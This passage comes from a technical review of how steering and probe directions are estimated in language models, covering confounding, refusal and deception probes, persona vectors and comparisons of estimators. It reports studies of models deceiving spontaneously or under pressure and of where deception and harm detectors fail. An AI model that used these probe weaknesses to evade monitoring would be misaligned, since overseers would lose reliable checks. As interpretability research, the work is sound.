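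Style and topic are different because they occur in both classes. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the shares of positives and negatives that come from context $k$. Within that context, let $\delta_k$ be the positive average minus the negative average, and $m_k$ the midpoint between them. Then

$$v = \sum_k \frac{p_k+q_k}{2}\,\delta_k + \sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,m_k$$

The first sum averages the concept's directions across contexts. If the model represents harm the same way in every context, all the $\delta_k$ are equal and the weights don't affect the average. If it represents a request about weapons differently from one about fraud, the average leans towards whichever is more common.

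The second sum is the confounding term. It contains the differences between contexts, and it vanishes when each context makes up the same share of one class as of the other. Balancing the dataset this way removes confounding but doesn't make the $\delta_k$ equal, so the resulting direction can still fit none of the contexts well.

In many refusal datasets, including the pairing of AdvBench with Alpaca described earlier, each source supplies only one class, so source and class are completely confounded. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trains a probe on 300 prompts from each of these two datasets and acknowledges that the probe may be using source, topic or phrasing. No estimator can correct this from the activations alone, because $\delta_k$ can't be computed within a source that contains only one class.

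*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing a refusal with a compliant response to the same harmful prompt, so the topic of the request cancels out. Every refusal uses the same template, which removes variation among the refusals but ties the template's wording to the label. According to the paper, the resulting direction may not cover the variety of natural refusals.

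### A test that reverses the link between style and harm

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, controlled the amount of confounding directly. They took harmful and harmless requests from a dataset called WildJailbreak. Some requests are direct, and others use role-play, hypothetical scenarios or obfuscation, which the dataset calls adversarial. In the training data, 95% of the harmful requests were adversarial and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. The formula above then gives

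$$v = \tfrac12\left(\delta_{\text{direct}}+\delta_{\text{adv}}\right) + 0.9\left(m_{\text{adv}}-m_{\text{direct}}\right)$$

so 90% of the difference between the two styles ends up in the direction. The researchers tested probes on requests with the same mix, with a balanced mix, and with the link reversed, so that 95% of the harmful requests were direct. The table gives the accuracy on Gemma-2B, averaged over 20 runs. CARE (Context-Aided Representation Extraction) is their own method.

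| Probe | Same mix | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 94.3% | 71.4% | 47.5% |
| CARE, shared direction only | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| CARE, shared and context-specific parts | 96.7% | 70.4% | 43.4% |

From the first and last columns, we estimate that the difference of means was right on about 98% of the requests whose style matched their label as in training, but on only 41% of the others. CARE's shared direction was right on about 92% of the matching requests and 81% of the others. The difference of means looks like the better probe on a test set with the same mix as the training data.

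The result was more extreme on a grammar task, where the label was whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. In the training data, this label nearly always matched whether the sentence had a relative clause. The difference of means scored 93.3%, 50.0% and 6.0% on the three mixes in all four combinations of model and layer. These scores are close to the 95%, 50% and 5% we would expect from a probe that detected only the relative clause.

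### Shared and context-specific parts

CARE gives each context its own direction but requires the directions to have a part in common. For a prompt in context $z$ with activation $h$, its score is

$$c = \hat w_0^\top h + \hat w_z^{\perp\top} h + b$$

where $\hat w_0$ is the shared direction, $\hat w_z^\perp$ is a residual specific to the context and perpendicular to $\hat w_0$, and $b$ is a constant. Both vectors have length one. CARE fits them together by minimising the classification error, with each context counting equally. If the context of a new prompt is unknown, the probe uses $\hat w_0$ alone.

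The method can also penalise a shared direction for working better in some contexts than in others, but tuning set this penalty to zero for Gemma-2B. Invariant risk minimisation, which trains a single classifier to be optimal in every context, used the same context labels but barely improved on the difference of means. The method's advantage therefore seems to come from the residuals.

One explanation is that the residuals capture the correlation between adversarial style and harmfulness. In training, 95% of adversarial requests are harmful, so a residual that raises the score of every adversarial request improves the fit, and the probe can fit these requests without including style in the shared direction. The last row of the table is consistent with this, because adding the residuals back makes the probe about as fragile as the difference of means.

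A residual could also contain real information about the concept, if the model encodes it differently in each context. To tell these cases apart, Karlekar and colleagues score each prompt with the wrong context's residual and measure the loss of accuracy. They checked this test on artificial data, using GPT-2 activations as noise. Swapping the residuals lowered accuracy substantially when the two contexts had conflicting concept directions, but barely changed it when the concept had the same direction in both and only its link with context was spurious.

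The improvement on Gemma-2B was unusually large. On Qwen2.5-7B with the link reversed, the shared direction scored 44.5% at layer 10 and 51.5% at layer 15, compared with 24.0% and 22.7% for the difference of means, but these higher scores are only about chance level.

CARE also did well on WildGuard, a dataset it had not seen. On 400 requests balanced by style and label, the shared direction for Gemma-2B reached 79.7%, compared with 65.2% for the difference of means. These results are for detection, and the difference of means was much more competitive at steering.

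The toxicity experiments changed the mix of groups between training and testing. In training, 65% of the statements concerned LGBTQ people and 5% concerned each of seven other groups. On Ministral-3B, the difference of means was 78.3% accurate on this mix and averaged 69.4% when one of the other groups made up 65% of the test statements. CARE's shared direction was more accurate in both cases, at 87.2% and 79.0%, but its accuracy fell almost as much when the mix changed. It was the most accurate probe in 11 of 15 tests on groups absent from training.

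### Why robust estimators don't remove this bias

In the WildJailbreak experiment, only about 25 of the 500 training requests, 5% of each class, broke the link between style and harm. If the styles are far enough apart for a median or trimmed mean to remove these requests as outliers, the weight on the style difference rises from 0.9 to 1 while the concept part stays the same, which makes the direction slightly worse.

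The greater cost is losing the only prompts that can separate harm from style. If we keep them, we can compute the difference of means within each style and average the two results:

$$v_{\text{balanced}} = \tfrac12\left(\delta_{\text{direct}}+\delta_{\text{adv}}\right)$$

Balancing the groups removes the style difference completely, but the estimate then relies heavily on about 12 harmful direct requests and 12 harmless adversarial ones. If a share $\rho$ of $N$ prompts breaks the link between harmfulness and style, and the prompts vary by the same amount in every group, the balanced estimate is as noisy as one from $4\rho(1-\rho)N$ prompts split evenly among the groups. For $\rho = 0.05$ and $N = 500$, that is 95 prompts.

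Like CARE, this estimator needs a style label for each training prompt. Karlekar and colleagues don't include the estimator in their main comparison, so we can't tell how much of CARE's advantage it would match. It would be a useful baseline because it has nothing to tune.

Collecting more prompts with the same mix makes the balanced estimate more precise, because it adds more exceptions, but as with corrupted pairs, it doesn't reduce the bias in the ordinary difference of means. A researcher would do better to put the same effort into writing harmless role-play requests and harmful plain ones.

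### Concepts that occur together

Confounding can also make unrelated concepts look similar. Suppose the presence of concept 1 adds a vector $b_1$ to the activation and concept 2 adds $b_2$. If nothing else differs between the groups, the difference of means for concept 1 is

$$v_1 = b_1 + \left[P(2\mid 1) - P(2\mid \text{not }1)\right] b_2$$

where $P(2\mid 1)$ is the share of prompts with concept 1 that also have concept 2. Suppose half of the prompts are harmful and half use role-play, but role-play appears in 70% of the harmful prompts and 30% of the harmless ones. The harm direction is then $b_1 + 0.4\,b_2$, and the role-play direction is $b_2 + 0.4\,b_1$. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are perpendicular and equally long, these two estimates have a cosine of 0.69.

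A joint regression avoids this by predicting the activation from all the labels at once. Each label's coefficient estimates its effect with the other labels held fixed. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, applied this to 256 visual concepts in photographs of objects, using a multimodal language model to label every photograph for every concept. They used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients to stabilise the estimates for rare or strongly correlated concepts.

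Zhou and Gerych measured overlap by the root-mean-square cosine between directions. Replacing differences of means with regression coefficients, which control for co-occurrence, reduced it from 0.171 to 0.111. Random directions in the same 256-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.063, so regression removed a little over half of the overlap above that level. The model's own directions for some concepts may overlap, and changing the estimator would not alter that. They therefore also trained small networks to transform the image and text representations, which reduced the overlap to 0.057.

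The differences of means still detected individual concepts better, with an average AUROC of 0.907 compared with 0.868 for the full method. Part of this gap may come from the extra training rather than the regression. But Zhou and Gerych expected a gap, because a difference of means can use co-occurring concepts as evidence. That helps as long as the concepts keep occurring together, but the reversed tests on WildJailbreak show that it can fail badly when they don't.

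The regression controls only for concepts that have labels. If nobody labels the prompts for role-play, the effect of role-play stays in the harm direction. The method has been demonstrated on images and would need testing on language-model behaviours, where the relevant concepts may be harder to list in advance.

### Separate directions for separate clusters

When a model encodes a behaviour in several ways, a researcher can keep several directions instead of averaging them. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this without context labels. At each selected attention head, the method clusters the positive activations into two to six groups and the negative activations into the same number. It matches each negative group with one positive group, choosing the matching whose directions agree most closely. During generation, it uses the direction that best fits the current activation.

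The main test used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always saying "I don't know". Across six models, the method improved on the best fixed steering method by 9.9% on average and by up to 23.5%. It also had an extra setting to tune, the number of clusters.

Wang and colleagues say the average of the matched directions equals the ordinary difference of means. This is true if the clusters within each class are the same size, but not in general. If 95% of the positive examples are outright lies and 5% are omissions, an ordinary mean weights them 95 to 5, while an average of their cluster centres weights them equally. Clustering can therefore give a rare behaviour more weight in the direction, provided the algorithm puts it in its own cluster.

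Clustering would also protect a group of badly formatted prompts, and it doesn't remove confounding. If all the positive prompts use role-play and none of the negative ones do, every matched direction leads from plain requests to role-play, however finely we divide the classes.

### Which lies the training prompts contain

Prompts in deception datasets often instruct the model to be honest or deceptive, because the instruction then supplies the label. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, both members of each pair contain the same true fact, cut off five words before its end so that the model could still complete it truthfully or falsely. The probe reads only this unfinished reply. If it could also read the system prompt, it might just detect the words "honest" and "deceptive".

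This design balances the facts across the two classes, but the instruction still differs. The direction may therefore include any effect of being told to deceive, such as playing a character.

The main experiment in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* uses the same kind of pair. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in its probes' performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. The facts were also likely to have a small effect because the same facts appear in both classes and largely cancel.

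The researchers wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They used logistic regression for every probe, so the differences between probes come from the prompts and not the estimator. The table gives the average AUROC over ten test datasets.

| Instructions used for training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default honest and deceptive personas | 0.689 |
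| Best single pair, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| Best deception type for each test dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test results to choose each winner. When they split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. So the match between training and test deception is partly real, although the best probe isn't always clear.

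The default probe did worst on a dataset in which the model has the correct information but faces pressure to lie. Its AUROC of 0.374 is below chance, so it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Training on lies told under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. In one example, the model played a spokesperson for an aircraft manufacturer, and the default probe flagged a truthful answer about known software problems. The researchers suggest that the probe may flag answers that go against the model's assigned role. The default probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

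Scores from the probes for six types of deception (evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies) had an average correlation of 0.85, so a dataset that contained only one of these types might work reasonably well for the others.

In deployment, models that deceive usually do so without being told to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared spontaneous deception with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The spontaneous examples came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to mislead the user, and another language model judged whether it had. At layer 35, the difference-of-means directions for spontaneous and instructed deception had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission when computed from activations in the response. At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were 0.052 and 0.008.

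These cosines let us estimate the effect of mixing examples of instructed and spontaneous deception. Suppose the two directions are equally long and have a cosine of 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees. If 90% of the deceptive examples are instructed, the combined direction is about 5 degrees from the instructed direction and 55 degrees from the spontaneous one. With an equal mix, it is 30 degrees from each. Adding a few spontaneous examples to a large instructed dataset therefore changes the mean direction little unless we give those examples more weight.

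The direction of transfer also mattered for Luikham's logistic-regression probes. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98.0% accuracy, while those trained on instructed deception reached at most 89.3% on spontaneous deception. The gap was much larger when the probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. After training on instructed examples, they correctly identified 99.5% of spontaneous honest responses but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

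Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them generalises better. The noisier labels from the language-model judge may also have kept the probes from relying on features of one setting. The study tested only one model, which rarely fabricated anything unprompted, and used scenarios written by a language model.

### Persona vectors and the forms of a trait

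A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy or malice. Researchers usually compute it as a difference of means between responses that show the trait and responses that don't. A trait like "evil" is broad, so the vector depends on which kinds of evil the responses contain.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) prompted OLMo-3-7B to continue descriptions of a malicious character and kept the coherent continuations that a judge model rated as evil. They labelled these using a psychological scheme with four categories: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Retaliation and idealism were rare throughout training, so they had little weight in the average. The researchers attribute this rarity partly to their prompts. The filter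 may also contribute, because the forms of evil that a model writes most readily are more likely to pass it.

They also varied the format of the prompts, using dialogue and narration as well as descriptions of what a character would do. Vectors from all three formats made the model's output more evil, although each format brought out different aspects of the trait. The table shows the average increase on a 100-point scale.

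| Training format | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |
| All three combined | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 |

The test format mattered much more than the training format. Combining all three formats gave the best result on narration but no clear advantage overall. Scores varied between answers, with standard deviations of roughly 20 to 35 points, so small differences within a column mean little.

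In a related check, *PERSONA* (2026) found that vectors remained effective on LLaMA-3-8B when different language models wrote the contrasting prompts. Neither result shows that the vectors point in the same direction. A score for "evil" can rise by the same amount whether the model becomes more sadistic or more calculating, so a researcher who wants a vector for one of these traits would need to score that trait separately.

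### Different vectors with similar effects

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt formats more systematically, using Llama 2 7B Chat and the 36 multiple-choice datasets mentioned earlier. The training prompts came in seven formats, which included an instruction, five worked examples, the answer letter, or some combination of these. Vectors built from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86.

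Sampling noise can't explain this range, because repeated samples with 200 or more training examples in the same format gave vectors with cosine similarities above 0.99. Part of the difference comes from token position. The researchers read the activation at the answer letter when the prompt included one and at the last token of the question otherwise.

Despite these differences, all seven formats shifted the answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best. This can happen if the model's preference between two answers depends on the activation's projection on some direction $g$. Two unit vectors that each have a cosine of 0.3 with $g$ then shift the preference equally, but their cosine with each other is only 0.09 if they are otherwise unrelated. A low cosine between two steering vectors therefore doesn't mean that one of them is wrong, although their side effects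 may differ.

The source of the examples can matter more. Bodin and colleagues computed a refusal direction from each of seven safety datasets, using the difference of means with 128 examples per class, and scaled all the vectors to the same length. On Tülu-3-8B, their steering score, which has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.730 for Do-Not-Answer to 0.990 for WildGuardMix. They drew only one sample from each dataset, so some of this spread may be due to chance.

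In the study of prompt formats, steering moved about a third of test answers the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering was more reliable when a dataset's paired differences pointed in similar directions. Braun's thesis also found that steering worked better when the two classes overlapped less along the difference of means. Vectors for these behaviours needed fewer examples to stabilise. For most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500.

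If there are many differences, all of the same length, their average cosine with the mean is $\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the average cosine between two differences. This makes agreement easy to check before steering, but a high average can hide a minority behaviour. If 90% of the differences point along one axis and 10% along a perpendicular one, the average cosine with the mean is 0.91, but the minority's is only 0.11. Plotting all the cosines would reveal the second group.

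Measuring agreement between the differences also can't detect confounding, which tends to increase agreement. Suppose the concept parts of the differences have length one and an average cosine of only 0.1 with one another, so their average cosine with the mean is about 0.32. If every pair also contains the same change of style, perpendicular to the concept and twice as long, the average cosine with the mean rises to about 0.91, but most of that agreement comes from the style change.

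## Comparisons of estimators for detection and for steering

To measure how much the choice of estimator matters, a study has to compute a direction with each estimator from the same prompts and test the directions on the same task. Even then, one direction may score higher because its vector is longer, the chosen layer suits it, or its estimator had more settings to tune.

In an early comparison, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), different methods found mostly similar sentiment directions in GPT-2 small, using positive and negative adjectives in short film reviews. The difference of means had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from logistic regression and 0.95 with the first principal component. On the words with the most extreme scores in ordinary web text, logistic regression classified words as positive or negative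 with 89% accuracy, compared with 81% for PCA and 80% for the difference of means.

They also ran a causal test on a larger model, Pythia-1.4B. For each direction, they replaced an activation's component along it with the component from a prompt of the opposite sentiment. On real film reviews, this reversed the model's prediction in 17.4% of cases for the difference of means, 16.8% for logistic regression and 12.3% for PCA. The vector's length doesn't affect this replacement, and they reported each method's best layer, so the gaps probably come from the directions themselves. A direction trained to change the output reached 53.5%.

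### Steering from the same pairs

Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours, with the same contrast pairs and layer (13) for every method. They chose each vector's multiplier using validation questions. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the steered model favoured the intended answer.

| Behaviour | Difference of means | PCA on differences | Classifier |
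|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 48 | 52 |
| Corrigibility | 90 | 68 | 82 |
| One-boxing | 64 | 48 | 50 |
| Refusal | 90 | 64 | 80 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 44 |
| Wealth-seeking | 62 | 56 | 54 |
| Average | 75 | 53 | 57 |

Every accuracy is an even percentage, which suggests 50 test questions per behaviour. With 50 questions, a score of 62% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the mean's lead on wealth-seeking could be due to chance. Its leads over PCA on refusal and self-awareness are too large to be explained that way. With negative multipliers, which steer the model away from a behaviour, the mean also reduced the intended answer's share the most on all seven behaviours, to between 10% and 28%.

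The classifier probably did worse than the mean partly because its vector was too short. On corrigibility, the vector's direction was similar to the mean's, but Im and Li set its length to the standard deviation of the activations along it, which made it much shorter. They tried no multiplier above 3, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap. Weaker steering also helped on questions where the unsteered model already favoured the intended answer. There, the classifier's vector raised that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 1 to 12 percentage points, whereas the mean's vector lowered it.

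PCA vectors had length one, so they could never move an activation by more than 3 units. On refusal, the intended answer's average probability was 64.5% with a positive multiplier and 63.0% with a negative one, so the vector barely affected the model in either direction. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the corrigibility activations did not separate by class along the PCA direction. We would expect this from centring the differences, which removes the contrast that all pairs share. The choice of layer may also have favoured the mean, since Im and Li picked layer 13 from a search that used only the mean's results.

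The ranking was less clear when the model answered open-ended questions and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Im and Li measured the difference in ratings between multipliers of 1 and −1. The mean had the largest effect on four behaviours and the classifier on three. On corrigibility, the classifier changed the rating by 7.58 points and the mean by 2.28. The directions came from full responses instead of answer letters, so the training data differed as well as the task.

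### Steering with vector length controlled

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, scaled the direction from each estimator in the table below to length one so that differences in length would not affect the comparison. They tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions, and tested it on five others. The benchmark covers 500 concepts and two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model served as negatives.

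A judge model rated each steered response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The table averages over both models and both layers.

| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
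| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| PCA on random differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on positives | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting, for comparison | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The paper's own method, ReFT-r1, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make responses containing it more likely. Among the simpler estimators, the mean steered best by a wide margin. Vector length is unlikely to explain this, and all methods used the same layers, so the gap between the mean and the probe seems to come from direction. The gap was about 0.2 at the earlier layer of each model but only 0.09 and 0.06 at the later ones, because the mean's score fell by roughly half while the probe's hardly changed.

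PCA was at a disadvantage because the main version used only the positive examples and centred them, so it could not capture the difference between the classes. Including the negatives made no significant difference. The ranking of PCA and the mean isn't settled, because PCA scored slightly higher than the difference of means on this benchmark in the contrastive-covariance experiments described earlier.

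The concepts may also be too simple to represent behaviours such as deception. Wu and colleagues took them from automatic descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, which tend to be about particular words. A classifier that only counted words detected the concepts with an AUROC of 0.914.

### A task where classifiers steered better

Beaglehole and colleagues found a different ranking when they steered two chat models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the translations from 1 to 5. Linear regression, logistic regression and a nonlinear method called a recursive feature machine all did better than the difference of means and PCA, and PCA produced no valid translations.

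A recursive feature machine fits a nonlinear predictor of the concept, finds the direction to which its predictions are most sensitive, uses that to refit the predictor, and repeats. This method had the best ratings overall. To check the judge, the researchers ran 15 programs that had received the top rating. Fourteen worked and passed at least five tests each, and the other needed one extra bracket removed.

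Beaglehole and colleagues describe this as regression methods outperforming unsupervised ones, but the difference of means also needs labels, so supervision can't explain its lower score. They scaled the vectors to length one, but the best steering coefficient could still vary by method. They also steered at every layer, so an estimator that performed badly at a few layers could have made the output worse.

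When the same researchers steered models between human languages, all five methods worked and received similar ratings. A classifier's advantage on code also didn't always extend to other concepts. The researchers used vectors to make Llama treat "Newton" as either the physicist Isaac Newton or the American football player Cam Newton. Steering with the vector from linear regression produced the claim that Newton was credited with inventing the first baseball. The recursive feature machine gave better answers, but this comparison has only a few examples and doesn't include the difference of means.

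### Detection and the choice of training pairs

PCA also did badly at detection in most of these comparisons. At the earlier layer of Gemma-2-2B, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference of means and from 0.77 to 0.16 for PCA when only about 1% of the test examples contained the concept. On HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, Beaglehole and colleagues found that a PCA-based probe was 77% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 92% for linear regression and 93% for logistic regression.

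Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared PCA with the difference of means in much more detail. They tested whether a direction could pick a correct program from four candidates, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They computed the direction from pairs containing a correct solution and a failed attempt at the same task. They tested 576 configurations, which varied in estimator, token position, prompts, source of the pairs, benchmark and model. They chose the layer separately for each configuration, so the choice of layer shouldn't favour either estimator.

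The difference of means generally did better than centred PCA on both BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external software libraries, and HumanEval, a set of simpler problems. In one configuration on BigCodeBench, choices based on the difference of means were correct 69–72% of the time across the four models, compared with 61–66% for PCA. When the training and test tasks came from the same benchmark, the choice of estimator explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on BigCodeBench but only 3% on HumanEval.

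Other choices had larger effects. With neutral prompts on BigCodeBench, the difference of means scored 71–77% when the researchers averaged activations over the program, but 48–54% when they used only the last token. On HumanEval, using only the last token worked better. The source of the training pairs mattered even more on BigCodeBench. Averaged over configurations, accuracy was 52% with pairs from the same benchmark, 35% with pairs from another benchmark and 22% with synthetic tasks.

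Ribeiro and colleagues then tried to remove irrelevant differences by making one small edit to each correct program to produce an incorrect one. On BigCodeBench, the difference of means distinguished unseen programs from their edited versions with 83% accuracy. But on the original task of choosing among four independently written candidates, it scored 20%, compared with 57% when they trained it on ordinary failed attempts. PCA gave almost the same results, at 81% and 20%.

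Closely matched pairs can isolate the wrong contrast. A direction that detects a small change to a known solution may not detect a different approach that fails. Replacing PCA with a mean made no difference in this case.

### Why a good detector may steer badly

Wu and colleagues' linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. This can happen because detection and steering depend on different properties of a direction. If both classes are Gaussian with covariance $W$ and their means differ by $\delta$, the AUROC of a direction $v$ increases with

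$$\frac{v^\top\delta}{\sqrt{v^\top W v}}$$

For steering, suppose a small change to the activation affects the model's output in proportion to its projection on some direction $g$. The effect per unit of vector length is then

$$\frac{g^\top v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The first expression depends on how prompts vary, and the second on how the rest of the model responds. Neither determines the other.

Suppose activations have the form $(c+n,\;n)$, where $c$ is 1 with the behaviour and −1 without it, and $n$ is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 2. The direction $(1,-1)$ cancels the noise and detects the behaviour perfectly. The difference of means is $(2,0)$, which keeps the noise and has an AUROC of only 0.76. But if the model responds along $g=(1,1)$, steering along $(1,-1)$ has no effect, while steering along the difference of means works. If the model responds along $g=(1,-1)$ instead,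 steering along $(1,-1)$ has about 1.4 times the effect of steering the same distance along the difference of means. The better steering direction therefore depends on $g$, which may be why steering with classifier directions worked worse than with the difference of means on AxBench but better for code translation.

Confounding can also affect detection more than steering. When Karlekar and colleagues reversed the link between harm and adversarial styles such as role-play, the difference of means performed far worse than their method, CARE, at detection but came much closer to it at steering.

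Their steering score is the difference in average log-probability per token between two responses, such as the openings of a refusal and a compliant answer, averaged over prompts and exponentiated. A score below 1 means steering has made the opposite response more likely than the original one. The style component of the difference of means raises the harm score of every role-play request, so it directly causes detection errors. In steering, it affects the steering score only if it changes the model's preference between the two responses. It could still change the rest of the answer, which the steering score would not measure.

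In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B about real entities and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". They report that the difference of means separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more.

The cosine between this direction and a refusal direction was −0.06. The refusal direction is the output weights for words that typically open a refusal minus those for words that open an answer. For any direction $g$, the product $g^\top\delta$ is the difference between the two groups' average scores on $g$, so the negative cosine means that invented entities scored slightly lower on the refusal direction than real ones. The worst-case guarantee for the mean assumes that the model's score predicts the labels in the right direction, so it does not apply to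 refusal here.

The main problem may be the labels, which recorded whether an entity was real, not whether the model refused. Taking the difference of means between refusals and fabrications about invented entities would give a different direction, which might steer better.

Galeone and colleagues took another detection direction, built from output words, and rotated it 15 degrees towards the refusal direction to improve steering. On new questions, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% without steering to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones. Only one of 55 questions about real entities led to a false refusal. A smaller test compared the rotated direction with the original on 20 invented entities. The original produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question, so we can't tell how much the rotation helped.

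### Reducing noise in the mean

If irrelevant features in the mean weaken steering, reducing their share should help. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tested this by amplifying the features that best distinguish the two classes. They used a sparse autoencoder to break each activation into features and ranked each feature by

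$$\frac{\lvert\bar a^+ - \bar a^-\rvert}{\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2}$$

where $\bar a^+$ and $\bar a^-$ are the feature's average strengths in the two classes, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are its variances. They multiplied the highest-ranked features by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100, rebuilt the activations, and computed the direction as usual. Since they also added back the autoencoder's original reconstruction error, the new difference of means is

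$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j\in I}\left(\bar a_j^+ - \bar a_j^-\right)w_j$$

where $I$ is the set of selected features and $w_j$ is the vector for feature $j$. With a large $m$, the selected features dominate the result.

According to the abstract, this raised steering success by 4–16%. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each score is the percentage of prompts that produced the intended behaviour with steering, minus the percentage without it.

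| Concept | Mean | Denoised mean | Probe | Denoised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 12 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Amazon reviews | 38 | 44 | 18 | 22 |
| Political speech | 20 | 36 | 12 | 22 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 2 | −2 | 8 |

For the mean, the gains range from 2 to 16 percentage points and average 6.7. Each concept had 50 prompts, so a typical gain of 6 points represents three prompts. The method also had two extra settings, and the researchers tried 35 combinations of them on Llama. If they chose the best combination using the same prompts, some of the gain would come from that choice. The added term also usually makes the vector longer, which could strengthen steering unless they matched the lengths.

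Still, results improved on all six concepts with both estimators, which is encouraging. In a second experiment, amplifying the features *outside* the selected set usually reduced success, which supports the idea that irrelevant features do harm. That experiment covered three concepts and used only the probe, so the evidence for the mean is less direct.

This method reduces the share of noisy features rather than the weight of unusual prompts, but it can still suppress a rare behaviour. Suppose one feature has a strength of 10 in 2% of the positives and is absent everywhere else. Its average difference is 0.2 and its variance is about 2, so its rank score is 0.1. Another feature has the same average difference but appears in every positive, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it scores 20. The method would favour the common feature even if the rare one represented the form of deception we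 most wanted to detect.

### A test that included the geometric median

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to report when someone had added a steering vector to its activations and to name the concept. They trained it on difference-of-means vectors, then tested it on vectors from other estimators, including a geometric median, all scaled to the same length.

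| Estimator | Cosine with the difference of means | How often the model noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.000 | 89% |
| Geometric median | 0.937 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.856 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.699 | 64% |
| PCA | 0.287 | 1% |
| LDA | 0.241 | 9% |

The model noticed the geometric median vector 96% of the time, probably because the vector resembled those used in training. Across estimators, the correlation between the detection rate and the cosine with the mean was above 0.9. A high detection rate does not show that the geometric median steers better. Noticing a vector also didn't help models resist it. In a separate test that steered five fine-tuned models towards wrong factual answers, all five gave the wrong answer more often than their original versions did.

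The cosine of 0.937 is more informative for choosing an estimator. It means that the median and mean directions were about 20 degrees apart. But each concept had only one positive prompt ("Tell me about" followed by the concept), which the researchers compared with 152 ordinary words such as "table" and "chair". The mean and median of one activation are the same, so the entire difference came from using the median instead of the mean for the ordinary words. The experiment therefore can't show how unusual examples of a behaviour affect a median direction.

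PCA's low scores may also reflect this design. If the researchers centred the differences, the single positive prompt cancelled out, as in the steering library that bamdad examined.

### Which estimators researchers have compared

None of these comparisons tested a coordinate-wise median, a geometric median or a trimmed mean for classifying prompts or for steering. The table shows how many of the studies above compared each alternative with the difference of means.

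| Estimator | Task | Studies | Result compared with the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Detection | 3 | 1 point more accurate on sentiment; usually less accurate on code; AUROC 0.29 lower on AxBench |
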